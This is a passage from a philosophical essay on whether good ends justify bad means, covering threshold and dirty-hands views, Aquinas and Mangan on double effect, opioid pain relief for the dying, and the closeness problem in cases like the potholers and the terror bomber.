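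Benjamin Kiesewetter replies that, on Jackson and Pargetter's view, Procrastinate cannot do everything he ought to do, because he cannot both write the review and decline to write it. Anyone who thinks it must be possible for a person to fulfill all their obligations together has to reject one of Jackson and Pargetter's two verdicts.

Even if both verdicts are correct, they don't help the fellow much. Accepting is wrong for Procrastinate only because he will not write the review. Professor Dispatch, who receives the same invitation and would very probably write the review, does nothing wrong by accepting. Way reports a similar example from Broome, in which someone ought to see a doctor and must take the day off work to do so, but would spend the day watching television. In each case the step is bad because the agent will not go on to do what it was for, whereas the murder would be just as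 wrong if the fellow went on to pass her reform.

The premise therefore needs only a small change, to the claim that whatever a permissible act requires is permissible *when the agent goes on to complete the act*. Accepting an invitation is permissible for a professor who goes on to write the review. Killing the don is impermissible even for a fellow who goes on to improve the college, so it still follows that she may not pursue the reform. Requiring only that the agent take the step for the sake of the end, as White's principle does, is not enough, because Procrastinate might sincerely accept in order to write the review and still leave the editor without one.

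A defender of the original premise might instead deny that accepting an invitation is a means. In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan distinguishes necessary means, which are steps in producing a result, from preconditions, which only put someone in a position to start. Eating breakfast may be a precondition of writing a paper in the afternoon, but it is not a step in writing it. This defense would exclude too much, because killing the don also only clears the way for a vote. It too would be a precondition, and the argument would no longer apply to it.

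### Giving up, thresholds and dirty hands

The repaired argument still depends on the premise that M is impermissible. Few people would dispute this when only college policy is at stake, but many would when the alternative is a massacre.

The simplest response to the conflict is to give up the end, as Anscombe would insist when the means is killing the innocent. This is harder to accept when the end is itself a duty. A government ought to protect its people, and it cannot simply drop that aim as the fellow drops her reform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's comment on the don suggests a reply. If improving the policy requires killing him, that is a strong reason against improving it, and perhaps no one ought to improve it any longer. Similarly, one could hold that a government has a duty to protect people by permissible means, but no duty to protect them when it can do so only by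 murder. The people left unprotected may fairly ask why their deaths count for less than the deaths of those the government refused to kill. To answer them, a defender of this response needs to show that killing is worse than letting die, and by enough to outweigh a large difference in numbers.

Defenders of *threshold* views hold that killing the innocent is wrong unless it would avert enough harm, in which case it may be permissible. When enough is at stake, they reject the premise that M is impermissible. Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, defended such a view in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), calling it "supreme emergency". He argued that Britain's bombing of German cities was defensible while a Nazi victory seemed close and Britain had no other way of striking back. In his view, that justification ended once the danger had passed, which was before most of the bombing took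 place.

The threshold is hard to locate. If someone may kill an innocent person to save a thousand others but not to save 999, then one more person in danger makes a murder permissible, although that person's life is worth no more than anyone else's. A defender of the threshold can reply that it is vague, like the line between a few grains of sand and a heap, and that there are clear cases on both sides. That is a fair answer to the puzzle, but vagueness is a more serious problem here than it is with heaps. The people who judge whether enough is at stake are often already committed to the end, and they are weighing deaths they will certainly cause against a benefit they only predict. A terror bomber, for example, knows that his bombs will kill civilians but is only guessing that the effect on morale will make the enemy surrender.

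Walzer had given a different answer in "Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands" (1973). In one example, a political leader must decide whether to order the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where his comrades have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the city. The bombs will go off within a day. The leader believes that torture is always wrong, but he orders it to save people who might otherwise die. According to Walzer, the leader does what he ought to do and is guilty of a moral wrong in doing it. Walzer therefore thinks the leader is correct to feel guilty, whereas on a threshold view, a leader who orders torture when the stakes are high enough has done nothing wrong and is mistaken if he feels guilty.

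Walzer's position is hard to fit into the argument. If "impermissible" means wrong to do, then Walzer agrees that the torture is impermissible and adds that the leader ought to order it. The leader, like Procrastinate, then has obligations that nobody could fulfill together. Walzer could accept this and say that some situations offer no innocent option. Or he could say that the torture *wrongs* the prisoner, and that the leader must answer for it, without its being wrong all things considered. (Thomson's bystander at the switch may be in the same position.) On that reading, however, dirty hands is a threshold view with an added obligation to the victim. The addition may be worth having, because a leader who expects to confess, resign or stand trial afterward is less tempted to exaggerate the emergency.

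### One means among several

If there is another means to E, the argument's premise that achieving E requires M is false. Someone who intends to take a job in Alaska could fly there or sail on a merchant ship. She can refuse to fly without being incoherent, because she may intend to sail. As Brunero notes, means-end coherence concerns only the means a person believes are necessary.

The moral argument weakens for the same reason. If the fellow could get her reform either by killing the don or by waiting for him to retire, the reform requires only that she do one or the other. She may not kill him, but she may still pursue the reform. Any other conclusion would be absurd, because nearly every good end can be achieved by some terrible means. A hungry person could end his hunger by eating a sandwich or, in an example of Broome's, by killing himself, and nobody infers that he ought to stay hungry.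 The original conclusion returns only if every available means is wrong, since the end then requires doing one of several things, none of which is permissible.

White extends his principle to cases where several courses of action would each achieve a worthwhile end. A person then has some reason to take the steps in each course, provided that the steps are not superfluous and he takes them as part of that course. A man who owes a friend thanks could take her out to dinner or send her a card. He has a reason to reserve a table as part of taking her to dinner, but not if he has decided to send the card. Moral objections also apply to each course separately. If he could pay for the dinner only with stolen money, he should send the card.

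In practice, the permissible means is often slower, more expensive or less likely to work, and people call the wrong one "the only way" when they mean the best way. Whether a means is necessary also depends on how narrowly someone describes the end. Killing the don might be the only way to change the policy by June, but not the only way to change it. If the fellow insists on June and the murder really is necessary to meet that deadline, the argument applies to reform by June, and she has to give up the deadline.

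## How double effect judges the means as well as the end

The argument against the college reform rests on the assumption that killing the don is wrong. It doesn't help us judge a plan that would kill someone without using the death as a means, as when a doctor gives a dying patient enough morphine to stop her pain and expects it to shorten her life. The doctrine of double effect is meant for such plans. It grew out of a short article by Thomas Aquinas on killing in self-defense.

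### Aquinas on killing in self-defense

The article, *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, comes from the second half of the second part of the *Summa*. Aquinas starts, as usual, with authorities against him. Augustine did not agree that a man may kill to avoid being killed, unless the man is a soldier or holds public office. Pope Nicholas I had ruled, in a case about clerics who killed a pagan in self-defense, that clerics may not kill anyone under any circumstances. Against these, Aquinas cites a verse in Exodus that clears a householder who kills a thief breaking in, and he reasons that defending one's life is much more lawful than defending one's house.

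Aquinas begins his own answer by saying that one act can have two effects, one that the agent intends and another that is "beside the intention". An act of self-defense may save the defender's life and kill the attacker. Moral acts get their kind, or "species", from what the agent intends, and the defender intends to stay alive, which is natural to everything, so the act is not unlawful. Aquinas then sets two limits. First, the force must be proportionate to the end, and a defender who uses more violence than he needs acts unlawfully. Second, a private person may not *intend* to kill his attacker. Soldiers and officers of the law may, as long as they do it for the public good and not from personal hatred.

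Commentators disagree about how much this permits. On the standard modern reading, which *Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* summarizes, a private person may use even lethal means if the attacker's death is an unintended side effect of saving his own life. In a study published in Rome in 1937, Alonso denied that Aquinas meant to rule out killing as a means, which would leave only killing for its own sake forbidden. Alonso's reading is hard to accept because Aquinas writes that a soldier intends to kill and refers the killing to the public good. Aquinas is therefore using "intend" for something done for the sake of a further end, so when he says that a private person may not intend to kill, he seems to be ruling out killing as a means.

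It is less clear whether the article covers a death that the defender is sure of. Aquinas describes self-defense as an act from which a killing "sometimes" results, which suggests a man who knows that his attacker may die, not one who knows that only a fatal blow will save him. But he also writes that nobody has to give up moderate self-defense to avoid killing the other man, which would be odd advice if defenders never foresaw the death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Aquinas may be forbidding people to adjust their efforts to the goal of killing, because someone guided by that goal would fight more viciously than self-defense requires. On this reading, the certainty of death matters less. The Catholic Church has settled on a generous interpretation, and the *Catechism of the Catholic Church* quotes the article and concludes that someone who has to deal his attacker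 a lethal blow is not guilty of murder.

The article is about attackers, however, and most modern uses of double effect are about bystanders. Weiss (2017) argues that Aquinas would have rejected these uses because he thought that only wrongdoers may be killed, and forbade causing the foreseeable death of an innocent person even if no one intends it. Cardinal Cajetan, commenting on the *Summa* in the early sixteenth century, was apparently the first to apply double effect explicitly to the killing of innocent people. If Weiss is right, the tactical bomber cannot appeal to Aquinas, but can still appeal to the doctrine that others developed from Aquinas's work.

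### Mangan's four conditions

Moralists of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries used double effect to settle particular cases, and later textbooks stated it as a general principle. The formulation that theologians and philosophers now often cite, according to Noia (2017), in *The Principle of Double Effect within Catholic Moral Theology*, is one that the Jesuit Joseph Mangan published in 1949. It allows a person to do something that he foresees will have a good effect and a bad one, provided that:

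1. the action in itself, judged by its object, is good or at least indifferent;
2. he intends the good effect and not the bad one;
3. the bad effect is not the means of producing the good one;
4. he has a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

Consider the doctor with the morphine, and suppose that the dose his patient needs really will shorten her life by a few days. (Properly used morphine is very unlikely to do this, but the case is traditional.)

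The first condition tests what kind of act he is performing. Giving a painkiller is a good or at least indifferent kind of act, so he passes. Injecting a large dose of potassium chloride, which stops the heart and relieves no pain, would fail, whatever he hoped to achieve. Murphy (2013), in *The Principle of Double Effect*, explains that the bad effect must not be the natural result of acts of that type. It must be possible to describe the act and its typical outcome plausibly while mentioning only the good outcome, as in "giving morphine to relieve pain". Murphy's example of a failure is a man who swings a sledgehammer at a windowpane to kill a wasp and says that he did not intend to break the window. He fails because swinging a sledgehammer at a window is a way of breaking it, even if he only wanted to kill the wasp.

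The condition assumes that some types of act are wrong in themselves but does not identify them. Murphy thinks that rape, torture and enslavement are clear examples. He also lists lying, but allows in a note that someone hiding Jews may lie to the Gestapo without acting wrongly. So even a defender of the condition can find it hard to say which types of act are always wrong.

The second condition tests the doctor's intention. He passes if he gives the morphine to relieve pain, and fails if he gives the same dose to inherit the patient's house. Murphy points out that he can intend only to relieve her pain whether he wants her to live another twenty years or does not care if she dies. In the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*'s version of this condition, the agent may permit the bad effect but not "positively will" it. Murphy dislikes this wording because readers may confuse intention with desire and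 think regret is enough to pass the test.

The third condition is that the good effect must not come about through the bad one. Morphine meets it because the drug relieves pain by acting on the nervous system, and would do so even if the patient lived for years. Ending a patient's life to end her pain fails this condition, because the relief comes through her death. The encyclopedia entry *Double Effect, Principle of* applies the same test to pregnancy. The test permits an operation that treats the woman's own disease and also causes the death of the fetus. It forbids an abortion that would make her kidney disease or tuberculosis easier to treat, because the benefit would come from the abortion and not directly from the surgery.

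The fourth condition is that the good effect must be important enough to justify the bad one. Relief from agony in the last days of life may justify losing a few of them. Relief from kidney stones, which are also agonizing, could not justify a lethal dose of morphine, even if the doctor met the other three conditions. A dose is also disproportionate if something less dangerous would work. When anesthesiologists asked Pope Pius XII in 1957 about narcotics that shorten life, he approved of them only if there was no other means and the patient could still carry out her religious and moral duties.

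Writers disagree about what follows when an act passes or fails the test of double effect. Noia reads Mangan's conditions as necessary, so that an act with a good and a bad effect is wrong if it fails any of them. Others treat them as sufficient, or as both necessary and sufficient. Murphy holds that an act may fail and still be permissible for some other reason. His example is a soldier who throws herself on a grenade to save her comrades. Absorbing the blast with her body is her means of saving them, so he thinks that double effect cannot justify what she does, but he still regards it as admirable. This may be right about the soldier, but if an act can fail the test and still be permissible, failing does not show that the terror bomber acts wrongly. Someone who wants to condemn him needs a separate premise about killing the innocent, such as the one Anscombe used to condemn Truman.

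### Whether the second and third conditions are independent

How much the second and third conditions overlap depends on what "intend" covers. If a person intends only his final goal, the second condition excludes bad ends and the third excludes bad means. Jean-Pierre Gury's influential nineteenth-century textbook divided the conditions this way, requiring the agent's "ultimate end" to be good. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre's *Bioethics in Brief* also has one condition for the further intention that motivates the act and another for the means. But Aquinas holds that people intend means as well as ends, and Murphy agrees. In that sense of the word, a doctor who kills his patient to end her pain already fails the second condition, and the third seems to add nothing.

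The condition on means does add something if it is about causes rather than plans. Porter (1996), in *"Direct" and "Indirect" in Grisez's Moral Theory*, borrows a distinction from Jonathan Bennett between a subjective condition, that the agent not *intend* the harm as a means, and an objective one, that the harm not actually *cause* the good effect. An act can meet one condition and fail the other when someone is mistaken about how a drug works. Suppose one doctor believes that her drug numbs the nerves, but it stops pain only by killing. The patient's death causes the relief, but the doctor does not intend the death. A second doctor wants to end his patient's pain by killing her, and gives a drug that numbs her pain at once and kills her days later. He intends her death as a means, but it does not cause the relief.

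The first doctor has made a dreadful mistake, perhaps a negligent one, but only the second has tried to use somebody's death. If that is the difference that matters, the subjective condition is the important one. According to Bennett, supporters of double effect have usually had this condition in mind, without being clear about how the objective one fits in.

Porter gives a reason to keep the causal condition anyway. Traditional moralists used the causal structure of an act as an objective check on what the agent claimed to intend. Without such a check, an agent could describe his intention by any good purpose he had. Since every act aims at some good, the doctrine would then forbid nothing.

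She argues against Germain Grisez, a Catholic philosopher who denied that causation decides whether a harm counts as a means. Grisez held that a woman may cut a man's throat if that is the only safe way to stop him from raping or kidnapping her daughter, and that his death is a side effect. For Grisez, a harm is a means in the moral sense only if it is the point of the act, or if the good result depends on a further act by the agent or someone else. A mother may therefore throw herself between her child and an attacking animal, because the same act saves the child and injures her, but she may not commit adultery to get her child released, because the release would require another act.

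Porter replies that euthanasia passes the same test, although Grisez condemned it. The doctor's injection ends the patient's suffering in the same act that kills her, and no further act is needed. Grisez answered that the doctor aims at death itself and would try again if the patient survived, whereas a woman who had only wounded her attacker might call an ambulance. Porter shows that this comparison is unfair because the wound has already ended the attack. If the wounded man kept attacking, the woman would strike again. If the supposedly lethal injection relieved the patient's pain without killing her, the doctor would have no reason to give her another.

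The argument is convincing, and it is a problem for others besides Grisez. If the doctor intends the death because only death will stop the pain, then a woman who can stop her attacker only by killing him seems to intend his death too. Several moralists of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, including Luis de Molina and Leonardus Lessius, accepted this and held that a person may intend to kill an unjust attacker when necessary to save his own life. They therefore did not need double effect to justify self-defense. Anyone who prefers Aquinas's answer has to explain how a defender can intend the blow without intending the death it causes, which is a version of the closeness problem.

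### One defect is enough

The first condition rests on Aquinas's principle that the goodness of an act depends on its object, its end and its circumstances (*Summa*, first half of the second part, questions 18 to 20). Murphy explains the object as what a person is trying to do by performing the act, and the end as the outcome he wants from it. A man who takes his neighbor's money to give to the poor has theft as his object and almsgiving as his end. Circumstances include the consequences and the rest of the setting. Stealing from a church, for instance, adds sacrilege to theft.

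An act is good only if both its object and its end are good. Aquinas quotes a saying that he attributes to Dionysius, a late ancient theologian, that good requires a complete cause while any single defect is enough for evil. Giving to the poor has a good object, but doing it to show off makes the act bad. Stealing in order to give to the poor is bad because of its object, even though the end is good. No amount of generosity makes up for the theft, because the thief also chooses the means, which has an object of its own.

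Mangan's conditions correspond roughly to this scheme. The first is about the object, the second is about the end, and the fourth includes the circumstances. In *Taking Aim at the Principle of Double Effect*, Keenan regards the first condition as the key to the principle, which he thinks has always dealt with acts that *appear* to have an immoral object. He observes that Aquinas, in the article on self-defense, separates the object, defending oneself, from the attacker's possible death.

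This separation could make the scheme useless if it lets people choose whichever description of an act gives the verdict they already favor. If "defending himself" can be the object of an act that kills a man, the terror bomber might say that the object of his raid is "ending the war". Noia discusses a similar objection by the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, which she calls the redescription problem. For example, a physician who gives a lethal dose of morphine could describe the object of the act as "administering morphine" rather than "killing the patient".

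Porter (2015), in *Choice, Causality, and Relation*, argues that Aquinas does not allow using an agent's overall good aims to redescribe her act. The object of the act is what she immediately chooses. It is always morally relevant and can be enough to decide the verdict. On this view, the terror bomber chooses to kill civilians, even though he does so in the hope of peace.

A distinction in question 18 helps explain why self-defense is not an exception, even though Aquinas seems to name the act after its good aim. Fighting well is by its nature directed to victory, whereas theft is connected with almsgiving only because the thief has decided to give the money away. Aquinas treats an act as belonging to a single moral kind when the connection is by nature and to two kinds when it is not, so a man who steals in order to commit adultery is guilty of both wrongs. The same idea appears in the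 article on self-defense, in reply to the objection that if a man may kill to save his life, he may also commit adultery to save it. Aquinas answers that adultery is not necessarily directed to preserving one's life, as warding off an attacker is.

This blocks the bomber's redescription, because killing civilians is connected with peace only through his strategy. It does less to settle the physician's case, since an injection of morphine is by nature directed to relieving pain and, if it is large enough, also to stopping the patient's breathing. Noia responds modestly to the redescription problem, treating double effect as an aid to judgment within Catholic moral theology, which has other grounds for its view of death, and not as a procedure that could produce verdicts by itself. That seems right, but it means two people who disagree about the object of an act cannot use the doctrine to settle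 their disagreement.

### Absolute and weighed versions

The traditional Catholic form of the doctrine prohibits killing an innocent person as a means to a good end, however large the benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a secular alternative, in which a reason that justifies causing a harm as a side effect may not justify causing the same harm as a means in the same circumstances.

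Let *S* be the smallest benefit that would justify causing a certain harm as a side effect, and *M* the smallest that would justify causing it as a means. On the weighed version of double effect, *M* is greater than *S*. Suppose that for one death, *S* is two lives saved and *M* is fifty. Someone who can save five people may then divert a trolley toward one person but may not push a man in front of it. Someone who can save a hundred may do either. On the absolute version, no benefit is large enough to justify causing an innocent person's death as a means, so pushing the man is wrong even if it saves a city.

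For lesser harms, both versions allow *M* to be finite, and sometimes small. A dentist who prods a sore tooth and asks her patient where it hurts is causing pain as a means of finding the problem. She needs only an ordinary reason to do this.

Murphy doubts that double effect serves any purpose unless some types of act are inherently wrong, though he makes an exception for the weighed version defended by the American philosopher Warren Quinn. This exception is more important than Murphy suggests, because whenever the benefit lies between *S* and *M*, the weighed version gives different verdicts on two acts that do the same harm and the same good, without absolutely forbidding any type of act. But *M* is as hard to locate as the threshold in Walzer's supreme emergency.

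### What an unintended harm still requires

Alison McIntyre's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on the doctrine lists three common misreadings. The most serious is that a harm is permissible as long as the agent did not intend it. The patient with kidney stones shows why this is false. A general who reports that the civilian deaths in his raid were unintended must still show that the target was worth the deaths and that he could not reasonably have avoided them.

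People also confuse the doctrine with the distinction between causing harm and allowing it. Both bombers cause deaths, but double effect still judges them differently. A person can also intend a death while only allowing it, as when an heir lets his young cousin drown because he wants the estate. The remaining mistake is to think that the doctrine treats every intended harm as wrong in itself, which would condemn the dentist and the surgeon who amputates.

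Proportion depends on more than the number of lives on each side. McIntyre reports that the theologian Peter Cataldo lists several factors, including how bad the effect is, how certain it is, how closely it depends on the act, and how strong the obligation to prevent it is. In *The Principle of the Double Effect as Preserving Integral Goodness*, Cataldo (2022) also restricts the principle to harms that the person would ordinarily avoid as impermissible. McIntyre suggests making this explicit with a further condition, that agents try to minimize the harm they foresee and look for less harmful alternatives. There is a precedent in the *Summa*, in the article after the one on self-defense, where Aquinas writes that someone who causes a death by chance while doing something lawful is guilty of it only if he did not take due care.

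Michael Walzer turned this into a demand that soldiers accept some additional risk, or give up some military advantage, to keep civilian deaths down, as well as refrain from aiming at civilians. His example is the Free French airmen who bombed factories in occupied France during the Second World War. Because the people living near the factories were French, the airmen flew low, which made their bombing more accurate but put them in more danger. Customary international law, as the International Committee of the Red Cross sets it out, likewise requires armies to take all feasible precautions, to warn civilians when circumstances permit, and to move civilians under their control away from military targets. McIntyre observes that philosophers who call tactical bombing permissible never mention a duty to warn or move anyone.

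Critics think this suggests that double effect explains less than it appears to. If the permissibility of a raid depends on warnings, precautions and the value of the target, perhaps these factors justify the raid and intention adds little. The criticism is fair against anyone who offers the four conditions as a complete theory of when people may cause harm. But a defender can accept all these requirements and still believe that a terror bomber who met them would act wrongly. Whether the defender is right depends on whether intention affects permissibility.

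### Pain relief for the dying

The doctrine's most familiar example comes from medicine and rests on the mostly false assumption that opioids such as morphine, in the doses dying patients need, are likely to hasten death by slowing breathing. McIntyre calls this a myth. She cites a 2003 research review by Nigel Sykes and Andrew Thorns, and an earlier survey in which Susan Anderson Fohr found a broad consensus among specialists that appropriately used opioids rarely depress breathing. Noia reported the same consensus in 2017.

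The word "appropriately" is important because an overdose of opioids can still kill. The research shows only that good pain relief does not normally require a dangerous dose. A doctor who *titrates* a drug starts with a modest dose and adjusts it according to how the patient responds. If he is aiming at relief, he stops increasing the dose when the pain is under control, whereas if he were aiming at death, he would have to continue. His treatment record is therefore some evidence of what he intends, much as moderate force is some evidence that a man is only defending himself.

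This is hard to establish firmly because researchers cannot randomly deny pain relief to dying people. They mostly compare patients who received different treatment for medical reasons, and those who received more may already have been sicker. In a 2015 Cochrane review of a related practice, sedating dying patients, Elaine Beller and colleagues found no sign that sedation shortened lives, but warned that the studies were of low quality.

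These findings do not refute double effect, which applies to a drug with a lethal side effect whether or not morphine is one. But the example can no longer be presented as a choice that doctors routinely face. In ordinary practice the risk of harm is small and the benefit is large, so a doctor can justify the treatment as he would most medicine. Repeating the example may even harm patients. McIntyre worries that doctors and families who believe in the lethal side effect will give dying patients too little pain relief. Noia notes that the Church worked out its teaching while it was still unclear whether these drugs hastened death. In its 1980 *Declaration on Euthanasia*, the Vatican repeated Pius XII's answer and explained that death is "in no way intended or sought".

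People who use the example often also assume, without saying so, that an earlier death would not be bad. If the patient agrees, she does not see her death as a harm, and the doctrine, which is about harms, does not apply. If she disagrees, perhaps because she hopes to see her daughter on Sunday, compassion does not entitle the doctor to shorten her life. Her wishes matter a great deal in both cases, and they do not fit naturally into a condition about weighing good effects against bad ones.

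*Terminal sedation* is a harder case. Doctors sometimes treat suffering that no painkiller can control by keeping a patient unconscious until she dies, without giving her food or water artificially. If she was not already close to death, she will die of dehydration. Chief Justice William Rehnquist appealed to double effect to defend the practice in *Vacco v. Quill* (1997), in which the United States Supreme Court rejected arguments for physician-assisted suicide. Timothy Quill, Rebecca Dresser and Dan Brock replied that year that the doctrine, if applied consistently, would forbid it, because doctors withdraw life-prolonging treatment intending to hasten death.

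A defender of double effect could judge the sedation and the withholding of water separately. Sedation relieves the suffering, and the patient's death contributes nothing to that relief. Withholding water needs its own justification, and often has one in the patient's right to refuse treatment. If she has refused artificial feeding, her doctor may not force it on her, whatever he hopes will happen. If she has not refused it and he withholds it so that she will die sooner, he intends her death, and the sedative he gave her earlier does not change that.

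## Where the intended means stops and the side effect begins

A doctor who withholds water so that his patient will die sooner intends her death, because his plan depends on it. In other cases an agent only needs to do something to a person's body that is bound to kill, and the death does not help him achieve his end. Catholic moralists traditionally held that a surgeon may not crush the skull of a child stuck in the birth canal, even to save the mother, because he would intend the child's death. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected, as Foot reports, that the death is not strictly a means to saving her, since the surgeon only needs the head to be smaller. Double effect should therefore treat this death as a side effect, as it does the death of the fetus when a surgeon removes a pregnant woman's cancerous womb.

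### Blowing up a man to clear a cave

Foot thought that Hart's reading fitted the doctrine's wording but made nonsense of the doctrine. In her example, a group of cave explorers let a fat man lead the way out. He gets stuck in the mouth of the cave, trapping the others behind him as floodwater rises. They have a stick of dynamite. In one version, the man's head is inside the cave and he will drown with the rest. In the other, his head is outside and rescuers will eventually free him. Using the dynamite is harder to excuse in this second version because he would otherwise survive.

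Suppose these potholers blow him up and explain, "We didn't want to kill him … only to blow him into small pieces". Foot expects supporters of double effect to reject this, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it, since the potholers would still escape if the man somehow survived the blast. The *closeness problem* is the difficulty of saying when a harm is so closely connected to an intended means that it counts as intended too.

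One of Foot's two suggestions is that the explosion of the man's body and his death are a single event under two descriptions, so the potholers cannot aim at one without aiming at the other. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, replies that people can intend an event under one description and not under another. A terror bomber may intend to bomb civilians without intending to bomb his cousins, if he does not know that they are among them. The potholers do know that blowing up the man's body will kill him, so perhaps an intention covers every description that the agent knows to be true. But the tactical bomber knows that in bombing the factory he is killing civilians, so this rule would imply that he intends their deaths as well.

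Foot also suggests that even if the explosion and the death are two events, they are too close together for the doctrine to separate them. She admits that the doctrine's supporters will have trouble saying how close two events must be to count as inseparable.

### Civilians who only need to seem dead

In his 1980 lectures, Jonathan Bennett argued that even the terror bomber need not intend to kill anyone. He began with a test that distinguishes the terror bomber from the tactical bomber. Suppose each had believed that his raid would kill no civilians, and had revised his expectations about the effects of their deaths but not about anything leading up to them. The terror bomber would call off the raid because he would no longer expect morale to collapse, while the tactical bomber would go ahead because he would still expect to destroy the factory.

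But the same test can divide the terror bomber's plan more finely. For morale to collapse, the enemy has to keep believing that the civilians are dead until the surrender. The bodies therefore have to lie lifeless for some weeks, but the plan would still work if the civilians all came back to life afterward. By Bennett's test, the bomber intends the weeks of lifelessness and merely foresees that the civilians will stay dead after that.

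The argument also works without resurrection. In McMahan's version, the civilians hide in deep shelters, their government thinks they are dead, and they come out after it has surrendered. Bennett also gave an everyday case with the same structure. A politician breaks up a trade union so it cannot call a strike in December. He is sure it will never re-form, but does not care what happens to it from January on. He seems to intend a month of disarray and only foresee the end of the union. Bennett could find no principle that allowed this verdict but ruled out the one about the bomber.

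Gilbert Harman suggested to Bennett that people's intentions may be no more fine-grained than their thoughts. If it has never occurred to the bomber that people could lie lifeless for a while without dying, he intends to kill them. That is probably true of every actual terror bomber. On this view, though, a pilot might stop intending to kill just by reading Bennett's argument before a mission, which would be strange.

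*Plans and their Accomplishment* states the general problem. When an act seems wrong because it uses an evil as a means, we can often make sense of it by supposing that the agent intended something close to the evil instead. In the paper's example, a man is told to go into a zoo at night and shoot the first mammal he sees, which turns out to be the zookeeper. He says he intended to kill a mammal, and that it made no difference to him that the mammal was human.

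If this defense works, it works for almost every killer, because, as McMahan points out, a person's death is very rarely, in the strictest sense, what brings about anything the killer wants. Mangan's condition on means would then forbid almost nothing. The absolute prohibition on killing the innocent as a means would have hardly any violations, and on the weighed version nearly every killing would need only the smaller benefit that justifies a side effect. Only a method that adds up good and bad results would be unaffected, and such a method gives no way to distinguish the two pilots. McMahan adds that this is a serious problem for people who reject pacifism. Armies can hardly fight a modern war without killing civilians, so people who permit some wars but condemn terrorism usually rely on the claim that terrorists *intend* the civilian deaths they cause.

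Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, thinks that Bennett overlooked a step. The terror bomber needs a convincing scene of slaughter and some way to produce it. He could have tried holograms or mind-altering drugs, but he chose to kill people, so killing is his means of making them look dead. This is a good reply about ordinary terror bombers, but McMahan observes that someone who accepts it may also have to say that a woman who uses a flamethrower to stop an attacker kills him as a means of incapacitating him, which Aquinas's followers deny. The reply also doesn't help with the potholers, because the blast clears the cave mouth and the man's death contributes nothing.

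Delaney discusses a case from Mark Johnston in which the deaths again contribute nothing to the goal. An enemy in an impregnable fortress can see the outside only on video screens, and will surrender if they show that nuclear weapons have gone off over civilian targets. The detonations alone are enough to make the enemy believe the civilians are dead. One could stipulate that anyone who makes it *appear* that people are dead, foreseeing that they really will be, counts as intending their deaths. Delaney rejects this as "backsolving", or adjusting what counts as intended to get the moral verdict one wanted. He prefers to say that detonating a nuclear weapon over people and killing them are too tightly linked for a rational agent to intend one without the other. But he concedes that nobody has found a precise standard for such links, so he gives closeness only qualified support.

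### What an agent plans around

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman identifies an intention by the roles it plays in a person's planning. Someone who intends an effect reasons about how to achieve it, rules out plans that would prevent it, and adjusts her conduct to make sure it happens.

The terror bomber does all of this to bring about the children's deaths. He works out what kind of bomb to use and when the school will be full. If he realizes that a troop movement he is considering would lead the enemy to evacuate the children, he decides against it. If he learns in flight that they have moved to another building, he changes course. The tactical bomber does none of these things. He would welcome the troop movement, since he could then destroy the factory without killing the children.

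Bratman's account also answers a question Di Nucci raises in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*. Suppose both pilots want to weaken the enemy, and both believe that killing the children would do it and that destroying the munitions would do it. Neither can be done without the other. Di Nucci asks how the pilots' intentions can differ if their motives and beliefs are the same. On Bratman's account, they differ in what each pilot has settled on and will plan around. Similarly, two people can have the same reasons to go to the sea and to the mountains but decide differently, and only the one who chooses the sea will plan for it by looking up the tides.

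The roles are less decisive against Bennett. A bomber could use Bennett's argument to claim that he reasons about how to make the children *seem* dead, rules out whatever would prevent that, and changes course to bring it about. In practice, almost everything he does to make them seem dead also brings him closer to killing them. But if he learned that the children were hiding in McMahan's shelters and that everyone believed they were dead, he would have no reason to go after them.

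The potholers have an even stronger claim not to intend the man's death. They have to work out how to get him out of the hole, and if the first stick of dynamite left him wedged there, they would light a second. But if he landed outside alive, they would climb past him and fetch a doctor. They plan to destroy his body rather than to bring about his death, but even that seems bad enough.

### Whether the plan needs the victim

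A simpler test is whether the plan would still work if the victim were not there. Foot uses an early form of it when she compares the tram driver with a judge. Rioters holding five hostages demand that someone be punished for a crime, and the judge can save the five only by framing an innocent man. If the man on the side track disappeared, the driver could steer there without qualms, but if the innocent man disappeared, the judge would have nobody to hang. Foot notes that if the man "proves hard to hang", the judge must find another way for him to die.

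The terror bomber fails this removal test because bombing an empty school terrifies nobody, while the tactical bomber passes because bombing a factory still works with nobody near it. An attraction of the test is that we can apply it without deciding whether the terror bomber needs the civilians to die or only to seem dead, since the plan requires them to be there either way.

Asking whether the plan would still work without the victim gives the wrong result for the potholers. They could all walk out if the fat man weren't there. The test picks out people whose presence is useful to the agent, and his presence is the problem, so it counts the harm to him as a side effect even though they use the dynamite on his body. It also counts the deaths caused by Johnston's nuclear bomber as a side effect, provided the enemy thinks the targets are inhabited, because his plan would work just as well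 if everyone had secretly left the night before.

### Only what the plan includes

The Catholic philosophers Germain Grisez, Joseph Boyle and John Finnis accept the narrow conception of intention that worries other defenders of double effect. They hold that an agent intends only his end and the steps by which he plans to reach it, so any other result is a side effect, even one that is certain and immediate. McMahan cites their book on nuclear deterrence as an example of the view that someone may use lethal force on an attacker intending only to stop him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an article in which Boyle applies similar reasoning to childbirth, where the child's death can be a side effect of saving the mother whether the surgeon removes the womb or operates on the child.

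On the strict view, the potholers intend to get the man's body out of the way and do not intend his death. Whether the terror bomber intends to kill depends on his actual plan. Boyle, Finnis and Grisez can reply to Bennett that although a plan to make people seem dead is possible, real terror bombers plan to kill them. This is a fair point, and it matters to these writers, who argued that nuclear deterrence is wrong because it involves an intention to kill innocent people. But on the strict view, a squadron ordered only to make people seem dead could drop the same bombs on the same people without that intention.

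Defenders of the strict view do not have to approve of that squadron or of the potholers. They hold that causing a side effect can be gravely unjust, and that people must ask whether they would accept it if they suffered it themselves. The potholers could hardly accept it if they were stuck in the hole themselves with rescuers on the way. That verdict may well be right, but it rests on a principle of fairness, not on the distinction between means and side effects.

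### Involving people in a plan

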